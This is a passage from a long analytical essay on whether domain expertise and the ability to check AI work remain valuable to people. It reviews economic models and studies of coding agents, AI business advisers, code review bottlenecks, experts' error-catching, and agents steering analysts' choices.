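The human advantage is (η_AI − η)d², which grows with distance. A manager who has only a few human geniuses should therefore give them the most distant questions and leave the rest to AI. In the short run, firms keep routine workers in their old jobs out of habit or because of contracts, but in the long run they replace these workers wherever AI gives better answers.

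If AI improves until η_AI = 1.1, human geniuses still get the most distant questions, but their advantage there falls from 0.25 to 0.025. That advantage is the most extra an employer would pay for a person over an AI. So people could keep doing the most advanced work while the premium for it almost disappeared. If η_AI fell to 1, the premium would disappear completely.

Agrawal and colleagues emphasize the case where AI comes close to human geniuses, but in their model AI replaces routine workers much sooner. It replaces all of them once η_AI is no more than 1/q². With q = 0.25 that limit is 16, so even an AI much less efficient than the best people would be enough, because routine workers do badly as soon as a question moves away from what they know. The model leaves out the cost of running the AI, but at $3 for a research calculation, that cost is unlikely to save many of their jobs. An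 algorithms course on its own mostly prepares students for this routine role, since it teaches known methods.

The model takes questions as given and doesn't cover who thinks of them or whether anybody understands the answers. It also assumes that AI never becomes more efficient than the best people. If it did, (η_AI − η)d² would turn negative, and the disadvantage of choosing a person would be greatest on the questions furthest from existing knowledge and smallest on those closest to it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks a little like this, since Alpöge supplied the starting point and Claude went furthest beyond what was already known. Physics still looks more like the original model, since agents there calculate superbly but haven't made a breakthrough.

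## Domain knowledge as a human skill

Unlike theory, much domain knowledge is held in one firm's files or in the heads of the people who do the work, so a model can't learn it from public text. Several studies test whether people who know a field get more out of AI than people who don't. There is much less evidence on whether models can supply that knowledge themselves.

### 400,000 coding sessions

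The largest study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), used a model to read the records of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as made by the person or by Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file or editing code.

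The model also rated how expert the person seemed, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely the person framed the request, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the person tended to correct Claude or the other way around. The rating applies to the task, not to the person's career. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the month-end case it gets wrong.

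Finally, the model judged whether the person had achieved their goal. A "verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change that matched the request, or the person's confirmation that the result was right. Anthropic then compared people of different expertise in sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate and above |
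|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Troubled session abandoned without any code | 19% | 5–7% |

When a session contained errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, novices reached verified success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent.

Most of the gain in verified success comes from moving from novice to intermediate, which adds at least 13 points. Everything above that adds at most 5. This weakens the popular argument, because by this measure Brethorst's veteran of a thousand payroll reconciliations would do only slightly better than someone with a working knowledge of payroll. Many more people have that knowledge or could soon get it. The measure may understate the veteran's advantage, though, since a billing rule can pass its tests, satisfy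 the user and still be wrong.

Anthropic also looked at whether a coding background matters. The model inferred the person's occupation in about 70 percent of sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary. A lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other occupations. The rates of at least partial success were 89 and 88 percent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software workers, and managers did slightly better than the software workers.

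### How far to trust the ratings

Anthropic's rating of domain expertise also includes technical knowledge. The Rust beginner lacks knowledge of a programming language, and Anthropic's example of an expert conversation shows deep familiarity with a codebase. A student therefore can't use the gap between novices and experts to decide whether to learn payroll or programming. Only the comparison between occupations gives evidence about coding background, and the gap in that comparison was about five points.

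A further problem is that the same model rated both the person's expertise and the session's success from the same record. Suppose expertise made no difference, so that 30 percent of sessions at every level of expertise ended in verified success. Suppose also that the model tended to rate people lower when their sessions went badly, labeling them novices in 20 percent of unsuccessful sessions but only 8 percent of successful ones. Out of 1,000 sessions, 164 would then have a novice rating (140 unsuccessful and 24 successful), for a success rate of 15 percent. Of the other 836 sessions, 276 would succeed, or 33 percent. Those are almost exactly the figures Anthropic found. Nobody has shown that the model was biased by this much, but a bias of this size would be enough to produce the whole gap.

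The signals of expertise and success also overlap. A person who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and any tests that pass then count as evidence of success.

Software logged the number of actions, so that measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the result. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of task and user involved. After adjusting for those, Anthropic found 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more output for each step up the expertise scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 percent more actions and 63 percent more output, though some of this may come from experts deferring to the agent rather than steering it well.

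The occupational comparison is less exposed to this problem, because a person's file names don't depend much on how the session went, but it has other weaknesses. Lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are not typical lawyers. The occupational figures also seem to be unadjusted percentages, so software workers may have been attempting harder tasks. Anthropic suggests that managers may score well partly because they are more likely to tell Claude when they are happy with the result.

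Anthropic never saw what happened to the code afterwards, so a "success" may have gone unused. The company also sells the tool, and its findings suit its customers, who would like to hear that anybody can build software and that their expertise is safe. The report concludes that "coding agents are not substituting for domain expertise," but the data can't support that because the sample contains only sessions in which a person was talking to the agent. Agents running without a person in the conversation make up a substantial share of use, and any replacement of experts would show up there. Anthropic proposes a sensible test for the future, which is whether experts' advantage shrinks over time. If it does, models are probably starting to supply the judgement that users now bring.

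### Who gains from the same advice

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by deciding at random who gets the AI. Otis and colleagues ran one in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, and Lokshin cited it in support of domain expertise. They recruited 640 small-business owners, including owners of farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp, and the others received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers tracked revenues and profits for about two and a half months, according to Columbia Business School, where one of them, David Holtz, teaches.

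The adviser had no detectable effect on average. Owners who were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can cost money without solving the real problem. Stronger owners tended to choose the suggestions that fitted their own business.

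These details fit Brethorst better than Lokshin, because the questions hardly differed. The difference came from telling a useful answer from a useless one.

However, the trial randomised the adviser, not the owners' knowledge. An owner with high profits may know the trade well, or may have a good location and enough spare cash to act on a good suggestion. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might prompt the owner for details about the business before recommending a price cut. Holtz concludes that people need expertise to complement AI, but notes some evidence that human coaches can fill the gap, and thinks a few changes would make the adviser useful to the overwhelming majority of owners.

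Expertise helps in different ways at different stages of a business. In a study of digital start-ups, *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cao and Bhatia (2025) found that AI increased the number of new ventures most among founders who had no managerial experience or advanced business education, according to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026). Together with the Kenyan result, this suggests that AI helps more inexperienced people enter a market, while experienced founders make better use of AI once they are there. Experienced founders would then have better tools but also face more competitors.

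*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) examines how far people can move from their own field with AI. In an experiment at the British firm IG, employees planned and then wrote an article for the company's website, some with AI tools and some without. According to Fortune (2026), the participants were web analysts who regularly write such articles, marketing specialists who do related work, and data scientists and software developers whose work is unrelated to writing them. Marketing specialists with AI did as well as the web analysts, but on some tasks AI did not close the gap for the data scientists and software developers.

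The technologists were the furthest from the field in this experiment, much like Brethorst's strong engineer who is new to medical billing. The evidence is weak because the sample was very small, as Charter, a publication about work, notes. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* reports only 12 web analysts and 26 marketing specialists. If the result holds more widely, knowledge of an adjacent field is enough, and a firm short of payroll specialists could hire bookkeepers.

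### Experts with cheap implementation

Unlike the Kenyan owners, who needed advice, social scientists with a coding agent already know their field and can hand over the programming. This makes them closer to the ideal worker in the popular argument. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 7 December 2026) reports a randomised trial that tests what such people produce when implementation takes less work.

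The researchers recruited 960 quantitative social scientists who didn't regularly use coding agents and gave 400 of them two free months of Claude Code. They surveyed everyone again after three and six months. An MIT recruitment notice, apparently for the same study, invited researchers from third-year doctoral students to full professors, so nobody was a novice in their subject.

The researchers with Claude Code started 14 percent more empirical projects than the comparison group. They also used AI more often for cleaning data (34 percent against 25 percent), for analysis (42 against 35) and for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives different assumptions (39 against 28). But they didn't submit or post detectably more papers. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) estimates the difference at 3.5 percent more, with an interval from 6.4 percent fewer to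 14.5 percent more. An automated grader, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the two groups' papers about equal in quality.

The interval is wide enough that papers could have risen as much as projects did. Six months is also a short time in academic publishing, and a project that began in April may become a paper next year. The trial probably understates the agent's effect on people who actually use it, because many in the control group also used AI and some people with free accounts presumably ignored them. Still, the pattern matches what Demirer and colleagues found among software developers, whose commits rose far more than their releases. Easier implementation increases the number of projects started more than the number finished, at least at first.

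If finishing a paper depends on the researcher's own knowledge and time, that knowledge is the bottleneck and should become more valuable. But if researchers are mostly waiting for data, co-authors or referees, the trial provides little evidence about knowledge. Anthropic's experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone in it was already an expert.

The trial also gives a reason for caution about the gap between novices and experts in the Claude Code sessions, which comes from a non-randomised comparison. The researchers separately followed 248 people who had taken up coding agents on their own. These early adopters started 24 percent more projects than people who hadn't, posted 27 percent more papers and scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on quality. That comparison alone might have suggested that the agent greatly increased output, but the randomised estimate was 3.5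 percent. Early adopters were probably more productive already.

### Who should write the rules

None of these studies varied domain knowledge while holding everything else constant. *What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) came closer, using a task that every firm with large software faces, choosing its settings. The database MySQL has 460 settings that are either on or off. Testing one combination can take hours, so engineers want to find good settings in only a few trials. Knowledge of how the settings interact should help.

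Srinivasan and Menzies used 49 such problems for which other researchers had already recorded the results of many combinations. Each method could look up at most 24 results. A language model was given four of them and proposed four more combinations, and a simple statistical program then chose the remaining sixteen. The methods differed mainly in where the model got its rules about the field. On eight of the problems, human specialists also reviewed the model's rules before the search began. The table shows how often each method was best or statistically tied with the best.

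| Source of knowledge | All 49 problems | The 8 problems with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 36 | 6 |
| The model lists rules | 36 | 5 |
| The model lists rules and checks each proposal against them | 44 | 5 |
| Documentation added to the prompt | 33 | 4 |
| Human experts correct the model's rules | not tested | 7 |
| Statistical search without a language model | 34 | 7 |

Adding knowledge helped only when somebody or something checked it. Having the model list rules worked no better than giving it examples alone. Giving it documentation worked slightly worse and succeeded on only 9 of the 17 problems with the most settings, perhaps because manuals rarely explain how a dozen settings work together. Results improved when the model reviewed each proposal and corrected the ones that broke its own rules, which cost about half a cent per run.

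The experts tied for the best rank on their eight problems with a statistical program that uses no knowledge of databases. Median results favour the experts a little more, since their rules beat the program on seven of the eight problems and matched it on the other. The rules mostly prevented the occasional very bad run.

The experts' changes are more revealing than the ranking. Of the 61 rules the model proposed, they accepted 47, amended 8, were unsure about 5 and rejected one. The rejected rule concerned PostgreSQL, another database. One of its settings ensures that data has reached the disk, and another protects against half-written pages. The model had proposed keeping the page protection on to reduce the risk of corruption when the disk setting was off. The expert replied that this made no sense if the aim was to reduce that risk.

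So the model already had most of the relevant knowledge, and each expert supplied a small correction in six to ten short emails. The corrected rules could then be reused in any number of later runs. Long experience didn't seem to matter much. On one problem, an expert with 4 years in the field and one with 30 produced different sets of rules, but both sets led to the same typical result. This evidence comes from nine volunteers, one kind of task and one open-weight model weaker than today's best. A better model would presumably need less correcting.

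### A payments specialist's account

In May, Brethorst advised experienced engineers to pick a real field and learn it. The next month, an engineer who had done that, writing under the pseudonym "the human in the loop", described the experience in *LLMs are eroding my software engineering career* (2026). The engineer had spent most of a ten-year career on payments and bookkeeping software, learning how card payments clear, how to keep double-entry ledgers, and how to build a transfer so that sending it twice doesn't charge the customer twice. Specialising had looked like a good way to stand out.

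A finance company then hired the engineer, partly for that experience, to rework its old payment system. The engineer wrote the first design document almost without AI. A manager replied that the documents were taking too long and suggested using more AI. The models needed some steering, but they could work out how to structure such a system, which the engineer had considered the hardest part and the one that takes years to learn. By June 2026 the engineer felt that another senior engineer with a model could match all this expertise, and described it as now "promptable".

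The engineer's explanation is that people had already written everything down. The web has plenty of articles on payments, along with technical documentation and blog posts on how to apply that knowledge. Models are trained on this material, which a person needs years to absorb.

The engineer next relied on debugging, until models began to solve about 90 percent of bugs on the first attempt. That left code quality and architecture. The engineer still finds agents poor at both, but complains that employers no longer care about either.

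This is one person's story, and the engineer still has a job and reports no fall in pay. But it is a counterexample to the idea that a field is safe because it took a long time to learn. A field that is hard for people can be easy for models, as payments was here. The engineer also knew payments from an engineering perspective, and that knowledge overlaps heavily with what companies publish so that other engineers can connect to their systems.

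Economists also publish their methods, and journals often publish the data and code behind a paper. In September, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a model on 4,452 of these data and code packages from five journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78 percent). It also made calculations more than ten times faster in 496 articles without losing accuracy, and added a new analysis that fitted the article's aims and assumptions in 923. Many of the discrepancies may be trivial, and deciding which ones matter is harder than flagging them. But checking and extending a published study used to take a trained economist, and a model can now do at least part of that work across thousands of papers.

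Engineering looked much safer not long ago. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 101 design tasks written by engineers and students in nine fields, such as choosing the parameters of a controller or designing a structure. Because such problems have many acceptable answers, software simulated each design and checked whether it met the requirements. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34 percent of the tasks overall and 63 percent in robotics, but no model passed any of the five tasks in analog circuit design. These scores are out of date, since the models date from early 2025, when METR put the time horizon at around an hour. They are still a reminder that fields can differ a lot at any one moment, and that a student can't easily predict which will stay difficult for AI.

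### What only the organisation knows

Benchmarks like this one are designed in a way that leaves out the knowledge needed to recognize what a task description is missing. Before accepting a task, Guo and colleagues asked a model whether the description contained everything needed to solve it, and the contributors filled in whatever was missing. At work, finding out what is missing is often most of the job.

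The payroll program shows how much the source of the knowledge matters.

| Where the knowledge is | Payroll example | How an agent gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Overtime starts after 40 hours in a week | From its training, or by searching |
| Written down inside one firm | The agreement with the union | The firm gives it the file |
| Unwritten, and particular to one firm | A promise to the drivers to round overtime up | Somebody tells it |
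| Unwritten, but common in the trade | A sense that a total looks wrong | Nobody can fully explain it |

Alderson's *A non-technical CFO is shipping better code than the agencies he hired* describes a finance chief who can't program but builds better software with AI than professional developers had built for the company. Alderson explains that developers struggle to catch up on the private knowledge an organisation accumulates over years. Business staff get tired of explaining the awkward cases and eventually stop pushing for what they need. Developers who do know the business can also anticipate what it will want next.

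The two stories are compatible. The payments engineer knew things that every payments company has to know, and companies had published most of them. The finance chief knew how one company works, which no model had been trained on. An agency could have learned about accounting in general from a model, but not why this firm closes its books the way it does.

Private knowledge protects people better than published knowledge, but students can't learn it in advance. It also tends to spread beyond the people who hold it. When the accountant in Anthropic's example tells Claude which reconciliation rules to enforce, those rules end up in a script that anyone at the firm can run. The specialists in Srinivasan and Menzies's study explained their rules in a few emails, and nobody needed to ask for them again. Firms have a strong reason to encourage this, since they no longer depend on a particular person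 for any rule an agent can read. The person is still needed to notice when a rule has changed or doesn't fit the case.

Unwritten knowledge that a whole trade shares is more likely to earn high pay, because its holder can take it to another employer. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes building a toolkit with Claude for exact calculations. Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the results were often correct but of little interest to scientists in those fields. Scientists rarely write down which results their field would find uninteresting, but the specialists Schwartz then worked with could steer the toolkit towards questions their colleagues cared about.

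Scientists' everyday use of AI gives some support to the idea that domain knowledge remains a human contribution. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When scientists were working out a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of the answers they received, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. When they were still looking for a direction, however, they often asked the model to propose what to investigate. The study comes from OpenAI, and it records what scientists choose to do, not what the model could do without them.

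## Judging and checking what AI produces

Knowledge of payroll law helps a firm only if the person who has it takes the time to check the agent's work closely. Brethorst thinks software projects are now limited by whether anybody can tell that the output is right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar claim about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). They argue that machines will soon do almost any work whose results can be measured, and that growth will then depend on how much of that work people can check. If so, the ability to check should become scarce in the economic sense.

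### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Their model gives every task two costs. The cost of automating it is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P)).

H is the number of hard-to-measure things the right answer depends on, so it is low for adding up hours and high for business strategy. K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data. If computing power doubles every year and nothing else changes, this cost halves every year.

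The cost of having a person check the result is

c_H = w × t / S.

Here t is the time a mistake would take to show up on its own, which is milliseconds for a typing error that a compiler reports and years for a bad investment. S is the checker's accumulated experience, which lets them foresee problems, and w is their wage.

Suppose t is 5 hours for a new set of overtime rules. A checker with S = 1 who earns $40 an hour costs $200. One with four times the experience who earns $100 an hour costs 100 × 5 / 4 = $125. One with five times the experience who earns $250 an hour costs $250. Experienced checkers therefore cost less only if their pay rises proportionally less than their speed.

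In the model, firms automate a task when the cost of automating it (c_A) is below a person's wage, and they can afford to check the result when the cost of checking (c_H) is below the most they would pay to have it right. Tasks fall into four kinds, depending on which of these conditions they meet. The payroll examples are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Payroll example |
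|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Calculating ordinary payslips |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Forecasting pension costs over thirty years |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Settling a driver's complaint in person |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Keeping the drivers' trust through a bad year |

Computing power appears in the formula for the cost of automating a task but not in the formula for the cost of checking it, so over time automating becomes cheaper than checking for more and more tasks. Suppose agents can cheaply do 30 percent of all tasks today and people can affordably check 50 percent. If agents reach 80 percent while people stay at 50, agents will be able to do at least 30 percent of all tasks with no one able to afford to check the work. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two shares the measurability gap.

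In the model, firms will still use agents in the risky zone, because the savings are immediate and other people bear much of the damage. An hour of checking also becomes more valuable. The model multiplies the work that people can't yet measure, which includes checking, by the work that people and checked agents do, with each raised to a power. If both powers are one half, ten times as much checked machine work multiplies the value of an extra hour of checking by √10, or about 3.2.

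Most of that gain would go to people with practical experience, since Catalini and colleagues assume that people build S by doing the work. They also expect the written content of even advanced degrees to lose value as AI models improve. On these assumptions, the checking premium rewards domain knowledge gained in practice much more than theory. They expect people who accept liability for an agent's results to be paid well too, partly for bearing the risk.

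### Whether machines can do the checking

The argument depends on keeping computing power out of the second formula, which Catalini and colleagues do partly by definition. Once a check becomes something a computer can measure, such as an automatic test, they count it as ordinary work that agents can do. They define human checking as whatever is left, so we can't use the model to predict how much checking people will do.

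The amount of checking left to people could shrink quickly. Machine-checked proofs have already removed the need to read some code, leaving people to check the specification. If software could do four of the five hours of work needed to check a set of overtime rules, one person could check five times as many sets. The gap between what AI produces and what people can check need not widen if machines take over checking as fast as they take over production. Experts speed this up whenever they turn their experience into a test or a set of examples for a model, which Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse.

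They reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two are likely to have the same blind spots. Goedecke makes the same objection to having one copy of a model review another's code. The objection is a good one when the check relies on a similar model's judgment, but it is weaker against a test that runs the program, because the test's result doesn't depend on that judgment.

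### Code review at 718 firms

The best evidence that checking delays production comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The paper uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, project tickets and calendar entries, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

Chen and Stratton compared how each firm changed after adopting AI tools with how other firms changed over the same period, including firms that adopted them later or never. This comparison is fair if all the firms would have changed in similar ways without the tools. Chen and Stratton think this is true because buying software involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, and the time these take probably has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

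After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30 percent more lines of code, made 20 percent more commits and opened 23 percent more pull requests. For the older assistants that suggest code, the increases were 12, 9 and 5 percent, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed projects and tickets closed after the code for them went live. Both rose slightly, by amounts that chance could explain, and the data rule out a gain from agents of more than 12 percent. The tickets didn't get bigger either, judging by predictions of how long each would take an engineer. Employment showed no clear change.

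Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Demirer and colleagues also found that commits rose far more than releases, but Chen and Stratton's data show where the extra code is held up.

The scarce input in code review may be reviewers' time or their expertise. If time is scarce, a firm can ask any engineer to review more. For example, a team of five who each review code for 4 hours a week spends 20 hours in total. If agents bring 23 percent more pull requests and each takes 10 percent longer to review, the team needs about 27 hours, or 1.4 more per person. Engineers who no longer write much code by hand should be able to find that time. But if only one senior engineer knows the system well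 enough to review changes to it, that person's load rises from 20 hours a week to 27, and pull requests have to wait.

The persistent bottleneck may therefore mean that the right reviewers are scarce. The extra comments and revisions also suggest that reviewers are finding real problems, which takes some knowledge. But Chen and Stratton don't report who the reviewers were or what they earned, and engineers may have used their spare time to produce more code because they prefer it to reviewing. If expertise is scarce, much of that expertise is probably familiarity with one company's codebase.

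Programmers disagree about this. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how agents affect review. In the theory, agents can make software better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises reviewing. The theory is a careful summary of opinion, and they present it as hypotheses to test.

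They also studied public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to around 14 percent, about the same as for code written by people. So projects that could have skipped human review mostly began doing it. For about 40 percent of agent-written pull requests, though, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with about 22 percent of those written by people. Whether agents' code is independently reviewed more or less often than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

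### What experts catch

Reviewers' expertise is worth paying for only if it helps them find more mistakes. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions, people who knew the task reached verified success about twice as often as novices, but those records don't include mistakes that nobody noticed. Experiments can measure how many mistakes reviewers miss because the researchers know where the mistakes are.

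In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at one large technology company did the same task with the same agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a hiring test for data scientists and asked for a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants had 30 minutes to do it with the agent, while job applicants had been given several days.

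As the instructions mentioned, the data didn't record who had actually left, so participants had to construct a substitute. An agent working without guidance makes an error called label leakage. For example, it might count people as leavers if their meeting hours fell sharply, then use meeting hours to predict who leaves. The model appears to be over 90 percent accurate, but only because it makes predictions from the same information used to define leavers.

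Ma and colleagues divided participants into experts and novices using a survey of their data-science experience. They graded each notebook (a document that combines code, results and explanation) on how much of the task it completed and how valid its reasoning was. They also tested whether participants understood what they had submitted.

| | Experts (8 people) | Novices (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
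| Finished a working analysis with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Experts spent more time exploring the data and questioning the agent, and finished less. Participants who pasted the whole brief into the agent completed 82 percent of the required parts on average and scored 51 percent for validity. Those who explored the data and broke the problem into steps completed 18 percent and scored 65 percent. Participants who delegated more finished more of the work but understood less, and both patterns were statistically significant. The differences in validity are much less certain, because only 17 notebooks contained enough work to grade.

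The last row of the table casts the most doubt on the idea that expertise protects against errors. Eleven of the 15 models had the leakage, and none of the people who submitted them noticed, including four experts. Only two people in the study noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, both of them among the five data scientists who took part. So catching it seems to have required specialist knowledge, but most of the specialists missed it.

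How the experts worked seems to explain much of their results. The three of the eight who scored zero for understanding had left the agent to work alone. One of them handed the job to three subagents, looked at none of their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before reading the result. Trust in AI made participants more confident in their work but did not improve the work. Asking the agent to check itself didn't help either. Two participants tried this and finished every required part, but both submitted models with the leakage.

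The time limit probably hid some of the experts' advantage, since they had too little time to benefit from working carefully. Ma and colleagues also gave participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. Seventy percent noticed that it wrongly excluded people who hadn't adopted a tool. Nobody noticed that its text described a correlation of −0.005, practically zero, as a meaningful negative relationship. Catching this error required very little knowledge of statistics, but readers had to be patient enough to compare the sentence with the number.

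Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar pattern among 36 people who did Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes passed every check despite containing a mistake. Participants easily spotted faulty code when a check failed, but when every check passed they often missed the mistake and remained confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the mistake but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person said they started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

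People also check less when they leave their own field. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers. The nine who worked in their own specialities and used the agent to write code reviewed every change it made. Three who took on unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and watched what the program did without necessarily reading the code. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) shipped a feature in the programming language Go with a month's experience of it. The developer had read every line but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

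These studies partly support Brethorst's advice, because they suggest that domain knowledge makes people more willing to check and better at understanding what they find. But they also suggest that an expert in a hurry may be hardly better than a novice at catching a hidden mistake, and may take much longer.

### Following the agent's lean

Judgement involves more than checking for mistakes, because many decisions have several reasonable answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make these decisions while the agent writes the code and runs the numbers. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences.

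Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advice service for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Participants made four analytical choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure the crop per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

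Participants didn't know that a coin flip had decided which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions to argue honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An option was therefore chosen 72 percentage points more often when the agent argued for it than when the agent argued for the alternative (86 − 14 = 72). We would see the same result if the agent settled 72 percent of the decisions outright and people made the other 28 percent independently, agreeing with the agent half the time by chance (72 + 14 = 86).

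Participants were 53 percentage points more likely to switch from a position they had already taken when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家.

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

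Both options were defensible every time, so nobody who followed the agent made a mistake. Accepting a reasonable suggestion about a fictional cooperative is a sensible way to save effort, and people might resist more when their own reputation or money is at stake. The study is also small and covers one task. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was 17 points, which wasn't statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's randomly chosen preferences alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

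The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison is weaker than the main result because the trial randomised the agent's preferences and gave all 50 participants an agent. But a firm that saw only these figures would reasonably want its analysts to use the agent, and might conclude it could hire less experienced ones.

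Following an agent becomes a problem when everybody follows the same one. Agreement among ten independent analysts is good evidence, but if all ten took the same advice from the same model, their agreement is little better than one analyst's conclusion. Outside the trial, nobody assigns agents their preferences at random, but agents do have them. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same health data under different descriptions. They always concluded that the exposure was linked to disease when the researchers called it alcohol, but did so only 12 percent of the time when it was called a vaccine.

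The researchers reduced the bias by writing better instructions. Stating that the goal was the total causal effect raised the vaccine figure to 28 percent. Pointing out which variables were measured after the exposure raised it to 46 percent, because adjusting for something that happens afterwards, such as taking medication, can hide part of the effect. Writing these instructions requires knowledge of causal inference, so theory can improve an agent's work before it begins. Even then, a gap of 54 points remained.

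Checking a finished analysis works less well. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents personas with different beliefs, and the agents drew opposing conclusions from the same data. Seventy-eight percent of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts, and 86 percent passed review by an AI. A reader of one well-argued report can't tell which other analyses its author might have run.

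To solve this, the researchers had agents run many plausible analyses of the same data, then measured how unusual a particular result was. They applied this method to an immigration dataset that 42 teams of human researchers had analysed. If the teams' analyses were typical of what is plausible, about 5 percent should have fallen among the most extreme 5 percent, but 13.5 percent did. People could hardly do this kind of checking by hand. It is also an example of the change Catalini and colleagues describe, in which a computer can measure something that used to depend on an experienced reviewer's judgement.

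### Having judgement and using it

Many experts in these experiments had the judgement they needed but didn't use it. The data scientist who handed everything to subagents could presumably have explained label leakage. The causal-inference practitioners could have defended either option, and on most decisions they defended the one the agent preferred. The popular argument for expertise depends on experts applying what they know whenever an agent gives them something to check.

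People also misjudge how much of the work they do when using AI. Ma and colleagues asked participants how involved they usually were, on a five-point scale from leaving everything to the agent to full human involvement. The researchers then rated what each person did in the session. Seven of the 12 novices overstated their involvement and none understated it. Experts were closer to the truth on average, with three overstating their involvement and five understating it.

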